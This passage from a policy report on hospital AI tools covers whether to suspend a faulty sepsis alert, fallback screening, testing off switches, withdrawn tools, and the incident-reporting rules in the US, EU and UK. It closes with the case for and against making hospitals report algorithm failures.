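With no fallback, the hospital would do better to leave the faulty alert on, unless staff would otherwise have caught more than about half of the missed cases early. If nurses screen by hand, suspending the alert is slightly better, but leaving it on would again be better if tired or untrained nurses found fewer than about 180 of the 500 cases.

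Repairing the alert quickly matters more than choosing between screening by hand and keeping the faulty alert. Screening by hand finds about 70 fewer cases a quarter than the working alert, or five a week. It finds less than one more case a week than the faulty alert.

If a fault only causes an algorithm to miss cases, the alerts that still appear are as reliable as before, so the hospital could also leave them on, warn staff and screen everyone else by hand. This would probably prevent more cases than either method alone, if nurses have time for both. It would be a poor choice if the fault produced many extra false alarms, because nurses would spend their time answering them.

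The committee promised to suspend the alert if its sensitivity fell below 50% in a quarter, and the calculation shouldn't become an excuse to ignore that limit. The committee should do the calculation when it sets the limit. If suspension would do more harm than the fault, the committee needs a better fallback or a different limit.

Evidence from hospitals suggests that switching off a good alert can lead to more deaths. IBTimes UK's *Palantir AI Software Saved Nearly 900 Lives at One Florida Hospital* cites a study of COMPOSER, a sepsis algorithm in two emergency departments at the University of California, San Diego. Sepsis deaths fell by 17% after its launch. If the example hospital had 50 sepsis deaths a quarter without its alert, the same effect would prevent eight or nine of them, so suspending the alert would lead to about 0.7 more deaths a week.

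RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports results for another Epic algorithm, which warns of deterioration in general. Among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 New Jersey hospitals, the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after launch, and the risk-adjusted odds of death fell by 18%. Both studies compared patients before and after a launch, so other improvements in care may explain part of the gain. The New Jersey hospitals had also spent years training staff and deciding how rapid response teams would receive the alerts. A hospital that prepared less may benefit less from such an algorithm, and so lose less by suspending it.

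### Testing the fallback

Screening by hand takes a lot of nursing time. The example hospital has about 550 inpatients at any time. If each patient needs a three-minute screening twice a day, the hospital needs 55 hours of nursing a day, or about seven extra eight-hour shifts. Few hospitals could find seven extra nurses on a Saturday night. Screening only the 20% of patients at highest risk would take 11 hours a day, but it would miss some cases among the rest.

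A hospital can discover such problems by switching the alert off on one ward for a shift, with extra staff present, and counting how many patients the nurses screen on time. The test also shows whether the nurses still know how to screen patients without the alert. The Polish colonoscopists may have lost skill, which is a reason to repeat the test every year.

The off switch also needs testing, because a score calculated before the suspension may stay on the screen and look current, or another algorithm may use the sepsis score as an input and fail without it. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* that Parkview Health and other American health systems now design the off switch before they launch a tool.

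A fallback should also work when the whole record system fails. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranks being unprepared for a sudden loss of electronic systems as the second most serious technology hazard of the year in *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026). If the fallback for a sepsis alert is a screening form inside the electronic record, nurses would lose both when the system fails.

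### Tools that hospitals withdrew in 2025 and 2026

Hospitals have publicly described withdrawing several AI tools, mostly because they were not useful enough. *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Baptist Health South Florida dropped a virtual assistant that guided patients to care, and that FMOL Health in Louisiana cancelled a billing tool before launch because it was far harder to install than the seller had claimed. *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine ended a trial of software for its cancer registry, a database of diagnoses, when accuracy levelled off near 80%.

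Renown Health in Nevada dropped AI cameras meant to prevent falls, which is the closest of these cases to bedside care. *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026) lists the cameras among tools that patients ignored or that Epic's own software had made redundant.

These ordinary retirements show that hospitals can stop using software they have paid for, but are no evidence of how well a hospital would act if an algorithm started to endanger patients. The University of Michigan's decision to switch off its sepsis alerts in 2020 is still a better example of that. Hospitals have little reason to publicise such decisions.

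### Who outside the hospital must know

Manufacturers have most of the binding duties. Hospitals have fewer, and much of the advice to them is voluntary.

| Rule or guidance | Main duty | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US device reports | Hospitals and manufacturers report deaths and serious injuries | Binding |
| US decision-support transparency rule | Makers of certified record software explain their predictive tools | In force since January 2025; the government has proposed removing much of it |
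| US discrimination rule | Hospitals look for tools that could discriminate and reduce the risk | Binding since May 2025 |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance | Hospitals monitor AI tools and share safety events confidentially | Voluntary |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers monitor devices and report serious incidents | Binding |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Manufacturers and hospitals oversee, monitor and report | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
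| British device surveillance rules | Manufacturers monitor devices and report serious incidents | Binding since June 2025 |
| UK algorithm transparency records | Central government bodies publish a description of each tool | Government policy |

### The United States

Under federal device rules, American hospitals have ten working days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the manufacturer about a death that a medical device may have caused or contributed to. They report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They can choose whether to report malfunctions that hurt nobody. Manufacturers usually have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again, but only five working days when they must act urgently to prevent substantial harm.

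These rules apply only to medical devices. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians if the clinicians can review the basis for the advice themselves, so it may be unclear whether a sepsis alert is exempt. Joyce and colleagues note that many tools for paperwork and administration fall outside the FDA's authority, and that some aren't covered by any federal rule. They describe federal oversight as fragmented among the FDA, the health department's civil rights office and its health IT office, while states add their own laws.

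In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, with comments due by 1 December. That request created no duty for hospitals or manufacturers. The FDA also lets manufacturers describe planned changes to a device in a "predetermined change control plan". As *PRIME 2.0* explains, a manufacturer with such a plan can avoid a new application each time it updates a model, which could shorten the wait for a repair.

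The transparency rule requires companies that make certified record software to give users 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, including how they tested it. The health department proposed removing these "model cards" in December 2025, so hospitals should check whether the duty still applies. Hospitals that depend on the information should also write the duty into their contracts.

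The discrimination rule requires hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics, and to reduce the risk that using them leads to discrimination. The rule doesn't require regular reports.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued its guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group. According to Joyce and colleagues, the guidance counts unsafe recommendations, declining performance and near misses as patient safety events. The lactate fault would therefore be a patient safety event even if every patient recovered, although it might never require a report to the FDA.

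### The European Union

The AI Act will require a hospital to suspend its use of a high-risk system, and to tell the provider and the national authority, if it has reason to think the system puts people at risk even when staff follow the instructions. The hospital must report a serious incident immediately, first to the provider. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system. Providers must design systems so that the people overseeing them can stop them safely, and must monitor the systems after sale.

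None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed high-risk uses, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices that need an outside assessment.

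Until then, the main reporting rules are those in the Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers normally have 15 days to report a serious incident, and less if someone has died. The AI Act will leave most reports of injuries from medical devices under those rules, to avoid duplication.

Hospitals that build their own algorithms have no outside manufacturer to report to or to monitor the device. Article 5(5) of the regulation exempts devices that a hospital makes and uses itself from the usual approval process if the hospital meets certain conditions. *Collaborative and Cooperative Hospital “In-House” Medical Device Development and Implementation* proposes giving the management board and a named system owner a key role in such projects, from launch through monitoring to removal.

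### The United Kingdom

Manufacturers in Great Britain have had to meet stricter surveillance rules since 16 June 2025, with deadlines for incident reports similar to the EU's. A separate change to the rules on medical radiation took effect on 1 October 2024, which the Royal College of Radiologists mistakenly gives as the start date for the surveillance rules. The radiation rules require hospitals to keep a list of software that helps interpret X-rays and other scans that use radiation. The list must include the company, the brand name, the current version and the years in which the hospital installed the original and current versions. Staff can use the list to check quickly whether a manufacturer's warning applies to them.

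NHS organisations in England must also follow DCB0160, a safety standard for introducing health software. The college says this makes them responsible for checking that their suppliers have a proper surveillance system. A separate duty of candour requires them to tell patients about certain incidents that caused significant harm. In the Saturday example, the duty could apply if a patient suffered organ damage after the alert missed their sepsis.

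The college advises staff to report problems to the regulator themselves through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the vendor also reports them. The scheme covers events that almost caused an injury or that affected someone's diagnosis or treatment. Vendors can help with technical details such as the software version, device identifier and error logs.

The transparency records describe what an algorithm does and who is responsible for it, but nobody has to update them within days of an incident. The policy does not bind most hospital trusts. A published record can also be missing important changes, as the outdated entry on the liver score shows.

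### What incident databases capture and miss

The FDA's public database of device reports is most useful for failures that someone noticed and linked to a device. The Blaze's *Would you want AI making decisions for your doctor* (2026), an opinion column based on Reuters reporting, gives the example of TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Before TruDi's maker added machine learning in 2021, the FDA had received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then, the agency has received at least 100 unconfirmed reports of malfunctions and adverse events, including eight serious injuries.

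The increase justifies an investigation but doesn't show that the AI caused the injuries. The counts aren't adjusted for the number of operations, which may have risen, and publicity and lawsuits can prompt more reports. The column also cites a study in *JAMA* that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault than unconfirmed reports, though they cover only detected faults.

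A missed case of sepsis would rarely reach such a database, because staff may never ask what the software did. A gradual fall in sensitivity from 70% to 60% produces no single event to report.

General databases of AI incidents can include reports of benefit as well as harm. OECD's *AI System Halves Sepsis Deaths at Florida Hospital* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is about a tool credited with saving nearly 900 lives. The number of entries in that monitor is therefore a poor guide to how many patients AI has harmed.

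ECRI (2026) points out that no central system tracks how often healthcare AI tools produce wrong outputs or how often these reach patients. In August, ECRI extended its free, confidential problem-reporting service, which has collected reports about devices since 1972, to cover errors and near misses involving AI. Its staff investigate each report, tell the sender what they found and publish warnings about wider hazards.

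ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% weren't sure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The sample is too small and selective to give a national rate, but it is worrying that about a third of the people whose job is to find such errors didn't know whether they had seen one.

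Manufacturers' own monitoring may not fill the gap. In the review cited by Dolin and colleagues, only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools had a surveillance plan, although some companies may have plans they haven't made public.

### Should hospitals have to report?

The best argument for a legal duty to report is that serious faults can be too rare for one hospital to recognise. Suppose a fault seriously harms one patient in every 20,000 alerts. The example hospital sends 4,000 alerts a year, so it would see one case every five years and probably blame something else. If 700 hospitals of that size used the same software, the fault would harm 140 patients a year, and a regulator that received even a tenth of the reports would soon notice the pattern.

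Voluntary reporting may miss many incidents. TechTarget's *ECRI* (2026) cites US government data showing that about half of patient safety events and harms go unreported. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to blame the user, and they can't see what happened at the bedside. Mandatory reporting has precedents in the United States, where hospitals must report deaths involving devices, and in France, where anyone who uses a medical device must by law report serious incidents.

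Opponents can reply that a law doesn't help people recognise an error, so the 35% in ECRI's survey who weren't sure would still not know what to report. A duty to report would also burden small hospitals most, and a public count would make the hospitals that search most thoroughly for errors appear the most dangerous. According to TechTarget, ECRI attributes underreporting to complicated reporting systems and to workplaces where staff don't feel safe speaking up. Penalties for late reports could make staff even more reluctant to describe an event as the algorithm's fault.

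These objections are strong against a duty to report every wrong output. The example alert produces 650 false alarms a quarter when it is working normally, and regulators don't need to know about them. The objections are much weaker against a duty to report only serious harm in which an algorithm probably played a part and decisions to suspend an algorithm for safety reasons. Suspensions are easy to recognise and should be rare. The report could be a short form giving the software version, the fault, the number of patients affected and the number of outputs over the same period, so that the regulator can calculate a rate. Keeping hospitals' names confidential would reduce the incentive to hide a suspension.

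Such a duty would still miss faults that nobody detects. Fang and colleagues argue that individual hospitals can't be solely responsible for monitoring performance, and suggest requiring vendors to make monitoring possible before anyone can use their products. They also suggest having an independent body oversee the monitoring, such as the American College of Radiology through its accreditation of imaging departments. The vendor requirement could help a small hospital more than a reporting law would, because the software would come with the logs and counts that staff need to notice a fault.
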